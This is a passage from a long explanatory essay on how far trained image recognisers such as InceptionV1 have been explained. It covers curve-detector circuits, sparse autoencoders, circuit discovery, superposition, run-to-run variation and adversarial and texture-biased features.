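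This does not make a recogniser of a few kilobytes likely. Every good recogniser may well need at least 100 kilobytes, but the evidence would have to come from failed attempts to make smaller ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a related limit for safety checks. Any fixed and reliable checking procedure has a complexity threshold beyond which it cannot certify that a system complies with a policy, even if the system does comply.

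Chaitin's argument depends on giving programs unlimited time. Some short programs run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever produce an answer. A useful recogniser, however, has to finish. If it must label each photograph within a trillion steps, a computer could in principle find out whether any program of up to a kilobyte is good enough by running them all, but there are more than 10^2,408 such programs.

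### Short explanations that are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find small explanations inside a network. Their networks are fully connected, like the last three layers of AlexNet. A circuit is a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. It is "sufficient" for a photograph if deleting all the other neurons leaves the network's output for that photograph unchanged. If 30 neurons out of thousands were enough to produce the label "leopard", they would be a good place to start explaining that label.

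Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for one photograph. A proposed circuit is easy to check by deleting the other neurons and running what remains. But nobody knows a method that finds such a circuit in a reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Trying every subset of one layer of 4,096 neurons would take about 10^1,233 runs.

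A circuit that has to work for every possible input is even harder to find, because just checking it means ruling out failure on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the researchers' test data but fails on other inputs. They also prove that the difficulty remains in networks with fewer layers, and that no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently.

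Some other questions about networks are easy to answer:

| What to find | For one input, or a given set of inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | at least as hard |
| A sufficient circuit, of any size, and one neuron it cannot do without | fast | unknown |
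| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of pictures and weakly to another | fast | unknown |

The last row describes how someone might look for a neuron that detects cars. This takes only one run of the network per picture. For the row above it, a program can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit is sufficient and fails without the restored neuron, but it may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automatic method, which removes one component at a time, is mainly good at finding circuits like this. That would explain why such methods sometimes give interesting results but often return circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

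These results concern the worst case, meaning that any efficient method will fail on some networks, but trained recognisers may not be among them. People solve many NP-complete problems in practice with programs that work well on most of the cases they meet. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating questions about single inputs into a form that these programs can handle. They accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. An explanation need not be the smallest possible circuit, and even a very small circuit could consist of neurons that nobody can interpret.

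The form in which a recogniser is written can also greatly affect how hard it is to check an explanation of it. Simas proves that if a program is given as a compact set of logical operations, checking whether one of its inputs can be ignored is coNP-complete, which is about as hard as the problems above. This holds even if the program has only two possible answers. Yet Simas could establish that the digit recogniser needs fifteen of its sixteen blocks without running it on 4.3 billion images, because it was a decision tree. Each endpoint of the tree has one label and a list of the values it accepts for each block. If two endpoints with different labels accept some of the same values for every block except one, the recogniser needs that block. Comparing the endpoints in pairs therefore covers every possible image. If the same function were written as a neural network, a reader would generally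 have no such shortcut, and this added difficulty would come from the way the program was written.

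## How much of a trained recogniser has been explained?

Proofs about the worst case leave open how much of a particular network people can explain with sustained effort. The most thorough attempt was on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers trained on ImageNet-1k in 2014. It has 6.8 million weights, about a ninth as many as AlexNet. A team at OpenAI, led largely by Chris Olah, spent several years studying it. They came to understand about 3,000 of its neurons fairly well, and one small group well enough to rebuild it by hand. That group and the neurons that feed it account for less than 1% of the network's weights.

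In this research a "neuron" usually means a filter together with its whole map of outputs, because the same weights produce every number in the map. By that count InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 to 10,000 neurons, depending on the layers included.

### Ten neurons for curves

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying a network as early biologists studied cells, one small piece at a time. They assumed that networks contain features, which are properties of an image that a person can usually name, that the weights join these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called all three claims speculative, and many researchers doubted even that networks contain such features.

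Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw and only a modest step beyond edges, which nearly everyone agrees the first layer of a vision network detects. The team picked ten neurons in mixed3b, the last of the five layers they call "early vision". These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle.

Researchers can find out what such a neuron responds to through feature visualisation, in which a program starts from a meaningless picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's output. For the ten neurons, this always produced curves, even when the team also rewarded the program for making varied pictures. Since everything in the final picture is there because it raised the output, the result is evidence that the neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to appear alongside them.

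Such pictures show only the extreme, so Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, also checked ordinary photographs. They concentrated on neuron 379, which has an output above zero in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and patches with no curve, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves. Weak responses, which are far more common, came from a mixture. When each patch is weighted by the neuron's output, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total.

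Cammarata and his co-authors attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that wrongly activated the neuron. They had some evidence for the mistakes: when they worked out which inputs had raised the neuron's output on a patch labelled as having no curve, they often found a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. They used the same check to address the worry that neuron 379 might detect clocks, since many of the photographs that excite it most are of clocks. The inputs responsible traced the clock's rim.

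The team used drawings for finer tests. A simple curve drawn at the right angle could push a neuron's output 24 standard deviations above its average. When the team rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded as the next one's rose. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded them off. But some barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the response by several standard deviations, so "detects curves at this angle" summarises these neurons well but doesn't describe them completely.

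Cammarata and colleagues expected this work to take a week, but it took months. If every ten neurons took even two months, 7,000 would take more than a century. The researchers reply that they had understood the basics at first glance and that most families of neurons are equally quick to grasp. That is probably true of the basics, but the months went into checking whether the first glance was right, and an engineer would want the same checks done for the rest of the network.

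### Rebuilding them by hand

Knowing what a neuron responds to does not explain how the network computes it. For that, the team read the weights.

The first layer contains small edge detectors. The second combines them into edge detectors that give the same output whichever side of the edge is darker. The third joins edges into short lines and tiny curves, and the fourth contains early curve detectors. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers are less selective than the final ones, because they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

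The fifth layer removes that fault. The weights from an early curve detector to a final one form a 5 by 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. If both detectors respond most strongly to the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. The final neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. If the early detector is tuned to the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative, so evidence for a curve at that angle lowers the total. For final neurons tuned to other angles, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

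If this account is right, someone should be able to write the weights by hand, without training. Olah did so with a small Python program, described in his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020). The program fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. He chose the weights from the explanation rather than copying them from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the two sets of detectors on drawn curves of many angles and radii, and finds that the hand-made ones approximate the originals. One known weakness is that the hand-made detectors do not cope with varied colours and textures as the trained neurons do.

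The team also put the hand-made neurons into the network. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he gives no figure. A figure would mean little without a comparison, since a network may lose hardly any accuracy when ten of its thousands of neurons stop working. It would be more informative to measure how much of that loss the hand-made neurons repair.

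The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, or 0.7% of the network's 6.8 million. Its explanation is much shorter than that number suggests, because most of its neurons belong to families of rotated copies. A person who understands one member of a family understands the rest, which cuts the amount to learn by a factor of perhaps fifty.

For one early step of recognition, the curve detectors pass Lillicrap and Kording's test, which is whether people can write a recogniser without training it. They are also the closest people have come so far to rewriting part of a learned recogniser as code. But curves are an unusually easy case, because a short geometric rule describes them.

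### The rest of the network

By 2020 the team had a much broader but shallower understanding of the other neurons. Olah reported that they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", and about 80% of the neurons in early vision. The five early layers have 1,056 neurons, which the team sorted into families such as colour contrasts, lines, textures and object boundaries. The team studied some of these neurons in detail but spent only a few minutes on each of many others, and it regarded some of the families as merely convenient groupings. The figure of 3,000 is therefore an expert judgement, and the team never put most of those neurons through anything like the curve tests.

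*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had predicted them, which is evidence against the suspicion that people find only what they expect. They make sense in hindsight, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this contrast at its edge. Olah and colleagues say that all seven kinds of evidence they used for curves, including the hand-set weights, can be adapted to this family.

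Later layers contain features closer to the thousand categories. One circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. It has one path for left-facing heads and another for right-facing ones, and each path lowers the other's outputs. Further neurons then respond to heads facing either way. This surprised the team, because a network could get by with a looser test for fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement. They checked part of this account by removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then mislabelled animals that faced right.

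Another neuron, in a middle layer, detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they probably arise because networks have more features to represent than neurons. One such neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

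Polysemantic neurons slowed the project badly. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could represent any of 25 possible relations, and a reader can't tell which ones the network uses. Olah said in 2020 that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". He challenged the field to fully explain one network, probably InceptionV1.

### Can a program name the neurons?

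Describing neurons by eye is slow and depends on who is looking. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT published an automatic method called Network Dissection. They gathered tens of thousands of pictures in which people had outlined about 1,200 kinds of thing, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, the program marks the regions where the output is among its highest 0.5%. It then compares the marked regions M with the outlined regions L for each concept:

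score = area of overlap between M and L / total area that M and L cover together

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the marked regions and the outlined wheels have the same total area, an overlap of just under 8% of that area is enough to make the neuron a "wheel detector".

The MIT team asked human judges to check the program's names for neurons in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes instead of ImageNet's objects. People could describe about three quarters of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer consistently, and they accepted the program's name for about 70% of those. Just over half of the layer's neurons therefore had an acceptable name.

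An acceptable name can still be wrong about what the neuron does. The OpenAI team compared their own descriptions of neurons in mixed3b with names from Network Dissection. Many neurons that looked like curve or boundary detectors had weak matches with whole objects, which such an early layer could hardly detect. For one neuron that seems to respond to whiskers pointing left, the program's best match was "cat". A program that chooses from a fixed list can't return a description that isn't on it, and high-low frequency detectors would have had no entry either.

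### What people can predict

An accurate description of a neuron should let someone predict its response to a new picture. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on 84 randomly chosen neurons from each of nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million weights.

Participants saw nine pictures that produced a neuron's highest outputs and nine that produced its lowest. They then had to say which of two new photographs produced the higher output. The example pictures were photographs in one version of the experiment and came from feature visualisation in the other. About thirty people judged each neuron. The experiment collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

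With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Guessing would give 50%, so someone who knew the answer in 60% of cases and guessed in the rest would score the same. The synthetic pictures, which the OpenAI team had often used as shorthand for a neuron's meaning, helped less than photographs for every network tested.

Neither size nor accuracy made neurons easier to read. The networks' top-1 accuracy ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but their readability scores barely differed. The newest designs in the set, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower on readability than GoogLeNet. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. Training on 400 million captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's million did not help much either. There was some reason to expect bigger networks to be easier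 to read, because they have more neurons and might need fewer polysemantic ones.

Even the 80% overstates how well we understand these neurons, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme pairs. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with the synthetic pictures they fell close to chance. Neurons that were easy to interpret at the extremes were not reliably easy to interpret with the milder pairs. The outputs of these neurons tail off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there is no obvious reason to think that the milder cases follow a different rule. People had apparently learned what the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron look like, but little about how it responds to the rest.

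The participants were untrained and saw eighteen pictures, so their answers do not refute the explanation of an expert who has spent weeks on one neuron. The test also treats each neuron as the unit that carries meaning. Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers partly so that others could build programs to estimate readability without paid participants.

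### Splitting neurons into features

If a network spreads one feature over several neurons, researchers need to look for combinations of neurons. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Write x for the list of outputs of one layer at one position in a picture. The autoencoder approximates it as

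x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i at that position. The constant b is the part that stays the same for every input. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the approximation close while also keeping a penalty low. The penalty is λ times the total strength of the features, and it drives most strengths to zero. Researchers hope that each direction then has one meaning, even where the neurons have several.

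Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the same five early layers that the OpenAI team had studied. The dictionaries were small, with two to eight features per neuron, and each was trained on up to five billion samples of activity. One second-layer neuron that the earlier team could not classify turned out to be part of several features, including colour contrasts and brightness gradients in different directions. Another neuron responded to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle.

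Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that the ten curve-detecting neurons left gaps in the angles they covered. Gorton found features that detect curves at the missing angles but have no neuron of their own. The curve detectors were the best-explained part of the best-explained recogniser, yet researchers had missed these features because they were looking at neurons one at a time.

Some neurons in the same layer respond to curves at two very different angles. For one of these, the autoencoder found a feature for each angle and a third for both at once. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a heavier penalty, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was a by-product of the method rather than something the network uses. The list of features therefore depends partly on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

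InceptionV1 computes parts of each later layer in separate branches with filters of different sizes. For the last two of the early layers, Gorton's main dictionaries covered only one branch per layer to save computing time. In later experiments across all branches of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the branch that holds most of the curve detectors had only about 80% of its weight there. Dictionaries for single branches therefore miss part of what the layer represents.

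One natural test of a dictionary is to replace the network's real activity with the dictionary's approximation and count how many labels stay correct. Another is to give someone only a feature's name and have them predict its strength on new pictures. Gorton instead presents well-chosen examples, checked at ten levels of activity, and does not try to show systematically that they are typical.

Newer work studies bigger networks and mostly measures how closely the approximation fits. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained three kinds of autoencoder on the final layers of CLIP, a vision transformer that learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, one that learned without labels. Autoencoders with larger dictionaries fitted new pictures better on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. But on CUB, a collection of bird photographs,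 larger dictionaries made two of the three kinds fit new pictures worse, apparently because they had begun to memorise their training examples.

A close fit doesn't guarantee that a recogniser still works, or show that anyone can say what the features mean. An error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size, so a small error can change a label, while a large one has no effect if later layers don't use that direction. Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet-1k's thousand labels, so results on them are only indirect evidence about recognisers that were.

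### Circuits for whole categories

The curve work started from the pixels and stopped well short of explaining any category. Other researchers start from a category and look for the part of the network that produces it.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, did this for vision transformers, including one trained on ImageNet. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. The components are attention heads, which move information between patches, and blocks called MLPs, which process each patch separately. Because the outputs are added together, a program can cut the connection from one component to another and leave the other connections in place.

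To find the circuit for zebras, they take a photograph x of a zebra and a version x̃ in which another program has removed the zebra and painted in a plausible background. They run the network on both. Each component v then receives this sum over the earlier components u:

input to v = Σ [ i·r(x) + (1 − i)·r(x̃) ]

Here r is the contribution of u, and i is 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. So connections outside the circuit carry only what the network computed for a picture without a zebra. The program goes through the connections one by one and drops each one whose removal hardly lowers the score for "zebra". If the network still labels zebras correctly at the end, the circuit counts as faithful. The circuits had up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods.

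This is a variant of the one-at-a-time method that Adolfi and colleagues suspected of leaving unnecessary parts in its circuits. The definition also tests a circuit on photographs that the network correctly labels as zebras. A circuit that called every animal a zebra could pass this test, so the paper separately examines how specific the circuits are.

Researchers can use the circuits to change the network's behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the circuits are real. For example, writing easily fools CLIP, which may label an apple an iPod if the word "iPod" is taped to it. Żukowska and colleagues located the circuit that carries this effect. They measured how the activity of its components differed between pictures with the misleading writing and normal pictures, then defended CLIP against the writing by subtracting that difference when it appeared. They also used the method to correct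 confusions between similar categories.

Still, a circuit of this kind shows how the parts of a network are connected, but leaves the workings of most of those parts unexplained. The simplified map of a standard 12-layer transformer has only about 2,000 connections, while a single MLP block in it contains some 4.7 million weights, eleven times as many as the whole compressed SqueezeNet. The circuit may show that the third block matters for recognising zebras and where its output goes, but not what the block does with stripes.

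The circuits also depend on which photographs the researcher happens to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that swapping a few photographs of crocodiles for other photographs of crocodiles can give a noticeably different "crocodile circuit". Their remedy works with any search method. It deletes each example with some probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this many times. A component stays in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and goes out if it is absent from more than that share. In between, the method makes no decision. The decisions that it does make are guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

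r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, then r is 5. This requires very stable components, because each run keeps only about a tenth of the photographs.

For African crocodiles, the method kept neurons for features such as teeth and left out one that responded to birds, and the resulting circuit was 94% accurate. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on pictures unlike the original examples, and used up to 41% fewer neurons. If removing a bird neuron improves the crocodile circuit, earlier circuits reflected the researcher's photographs as well as the network.

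*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* estimates how much of a network one category needs by pruning networks separately for each category and scoring how well the remaining connections could stand in for the original output neuron. A median of 5% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned score. With about 13% left, the score was typically 88% higher than before pruning. The researchers suggest that the full network has to suppress competing paths, and that pruning removes them. If so, the small circuit detects the category better than the original but is a poor account of how the original decides, because it omits the competing paths. Some pairs of categories shared less than 1% of their circuitry and others more than 99%, so a thousand category circuits would overlap very unevenly.

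### What share has passed a test?

The answer for InceptionV1 depends heavily on what counts as a test and on what one counts.

| Standard | What meets it | Rough share of InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| People rebuilt it by hand and compared the copy with the original | The curve circuit, about 50,000 weights | 0.7% of weights |
| The same standard, counted in neurons | A few hundred neurons in five layers | 2% to 10% of neurons |
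| Experts judged that they understood it "quite well" | About 3,000 neurons | 30% of neurons |

A reasonable estimate is that about 1% of the recogniser has an explanation that passed a demanding test. That could be too high, because the hand-made curve detectors don't handle colour and texture properly, and Gorton later found curve features that they leave out. If the test required a copy that works equally well on every photograph, the figure would be zero. The estimate could also be too low. The high-low frequency detectors and the dog-head circuit passed some of the same checks, and including everything that did so might bring the total to several per cent. The 30% figure is based on judgement, and the experiments with paid participants give reason to distrust judgements based on a neuron's most striking pictures.

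Counting weights is questionable because so many of them are redundant. The curve circuit's 50,000 weights would be 12% of the total in the compressed SqueezeNet. But the circuit would shrink too, because many of its neurons are rotated copies, so its share of the necessary information could be above or below 1%.

The tested share is probably lower for any other 1,000-category recogniser. Olah and colleagues also saw curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a residual network. This suggests that some of the explanation would carry over, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal. The explained parts are also mostly in the early layers, where geometry helps to explain them. None of this work traces a category from pixels to label in steps a person could check.

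The 1% figure reflects how little work has been done as much as how hard the work is. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda says that very few people ever worked on image circuits and that most of the field has since turned to language models. In the curve project, a small group explained 50,000 weights over some months. That gives little idea of how much longer the later layers would take, because their features have no geometry to organise them and a single neuron may represent both a cat's face and the front of a car.

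## What difficulty does deep learning add?

Deep learning causes only part of the difficulty in explaining a recogniser. The polysemantic neurons that slowed the work on InceptionV1 are one example, since hand-written programs rarely contain anything like them. Some of the difficulty would arise with any method that fits a program to labelled photographs, and some may arise with any program that scores well on ImageNet-1k.

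### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by storing three colours in two numbers. The same arithmetic works for a layer of two neurons that has to represent whiskers, wheels and lettering. Suppose that each feature, at full strength, adds these amounts to the two outputs, which can be negative in this example:

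| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | −1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lettering | 0.5 | −0.87 |

The three pairs of numbers, drawn as arrows, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which is as far apart as three directions on a flat sheet can be. Neuron 1's activation rises by the same amount for wheels as for lettering, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find that it responds to two unrelated things.

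The next layer can still separate the features. To get a score for wheels, it multiplies the first output by 0.5 and the second by 0.87, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. It scores the other features in the same way, using their rows of the table. If the photograph contains only wheels, the scores are:

- whiskers: max(0, −0.5) = 0
- wheels: max(0, 0.25 + 0.75) = 1
- lettering: max(0, 0.25 − 0.75) = 0

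If the photograph contains wheels and lettering but no whiskers, wheels and lettering each score 0.5 and whiskers score 0, so the layer finds the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the outputs cancel to zero, the same result as when none are present. Faint wheels, at a third of full strength, give the same outputs as full-strength wheels with lettering and whiskers each at two thirds.

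Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks learn to use it under this condition. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

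Larger layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if the features' directions are well spread, a layer of d neurons can identify any set of up to roughly √d features that are present together, or about 64 for AlexNet's layers of 4,096 neurons. Such a layer can also identify most larger sets, up to a size that grows almost in proportion to d.

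The evidence from real recognisers is less direct, because nobody has a list of the features they should contain. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. But Gorton's sparse autoencoders split several mixed neurons in InceptionV1 into features that make sense, as one would expect if superposition were the cause.

Making networks bigger seems unlikely, on its own, to remove superposition by giving every feature its own neuron. In a related test, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted neurons that respond alike in independently trained networks. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion weights, the count grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many neurons gave only three to five times as many shared ones.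 They also asked a language model whether the twenty pictures that activated each neuron most strongly had one thing in common. As the networks grew, the answer was yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the others. The networks were general-purpose vision models and image generators, not ImageNet-1k recognisers.

Most of this difficulty comes from deep learning. The task affects how many features are worth having, but it does not require a program to mix them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, to the fact that training chooses the feature directions, and these need not line up with the neurons fixed by the network's design. A programmer short of memory could also pack three values into two numbers, but would have to write down how to unpack them.

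### Different runs, different networks

Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, usually end up about equally accurate but with different weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained a slightly modified AlexNet four times from different starting weights, and the top-1 accuracies all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the researchers paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose outputs on the validation photographs were most similar.

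In the first layer, the best pairs had a correlation close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Agreement was highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lowest in the fourth. Some features seemed to exist in only one of the two networks. *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* (2019) cites a later comparison of VGG and residual networks, in which only a tiny share of a layer's neurons matched closely. Training settings also matter. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, fell into distinct groups according to the size of the training steps, even though many had similar accuracy.

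Superposition may account for some of this disagreement. Suppose a neuron in one network represents a single feature, while its closest counterpart in another network mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features vary independently, the two neurons correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58, although both networks contain the feature. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found that two runs of a toy network could share features while almost none of their neurons correlated above 0.5.

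They then trained pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet, and compared features found by sparse autoencoders rather than comparing neurons. The features agreed more than the neurons did in the late layers of both designs and in a middle layer of the transformer, but less in a middle layer of ResNet-50. Independently trained recognisers therefore probably have more in common than a comparison of their neurons shows. How much more is uncertain, because the autoencoders make errors and might create some of the agreement.

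Autoencoders also vary from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of a language model, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features appeared in every run. This may matter less than the figure suggests, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the information that matters to the network's predictions. The other features each have little effect, and different runs seem to divide the same small group of directions in different ways.

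This variation has little effect on accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a test in which the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50s, trained on ImageNet from different random seeds, were only half a percentage point apart. Even that gap comes mostly from chance in the choice of test photographs, according to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023). An engineer could use any of the 50 networks, but someone who had explained one would have to check which parts of the explanation applied to the next.

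Recognisers built without deep learning also depend on arbitrary choices. Two programmers would write different ones, and the visual vocabulary behind Fisher vectors depends on where its clusters start. But once that vocabulary is fixed, standard training of the final weighted sums has a single best solution, which every run approaches. In a deep network, chance affects every layer. Training also leaves the network with many more weights than the job needs, as the compressed networks showed.

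### Training on labels that look wrong

Recognisers also use patterns that people do not. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network gives them a different label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations change real patterns that help to predict the label but that people cannot see.

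They defined the patterns for a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an opponent has made the worst permitted small change δ to every picture x:

useful: average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that is useful but not robust predicts the label well on ordinary photographs, but a tiny change can reverse it.

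To test whether recognisers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only these features would help. They took a picture of a dog, for example, and chose another category, such as "cat". They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network labelled the picture "cat", then stored it with that label. To a person, the pictures in these sets seem to have the wrong labels. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

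| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. In that version, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible dogs would call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Networks of other designs learned from them too, so the alterations did not merely encode the first network's weights.

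Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. Their conclusion is a little too strong, since people can learn to use unfamiliar patterns once someone points them out. But it counts against explanations such as "it has pointed ears and a masked face", because even if the network uses the ears, it may also use an unnamed pattern that nobody can see.

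Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried training methods that don't use labels, such as learning to fill in missing parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks that learned only from the non-robust patterns kept as little as 31% of their normal accuracy, depending on the method, while those that learned from the robust patterns always kept at least 79%. The non-robust patterns may therefore be shortcuts that help mainly with learning labels. Some adversarial examples may not involve patterns in the data, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs".

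Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation. When features share neurons, each one slightly affects the scores of the others. Suppose a thousand features each overlap with "leopard spots" by 0.1. Raising each by only 0.01 adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 to the score for spots, as if the spots were there at full strength. So many features rarely rise together in normal photographs, but an attacker can alter an image so that they do.

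Gorton and Lewis draw part of their evidence from adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered pictures with the correct labels. This training reduced superposition in toy networks. In versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, sparse autoencoders reproduced the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks also had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether changing superposition affects robustness in a real recogniser, because nobody knows how to change its superposition directly.

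If they are right, deep learning causes some of this difficulty. It is less clear why a network of a different design, with its own arrangement of features, would learn so much from another network's interference. The simplest reading of the mislabelled-picture experiment is still that many of these patterns are in the photographs, where any method that searches the data for whatever predicts the labels can find them. Someone writing a recogniser by hand would leave them out only because nobody knows what they are, and the program might be less accurate without them.

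### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Other patterns are visible to people, but people give them less weight than networks do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software to repaint pictures of objects with the texture of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

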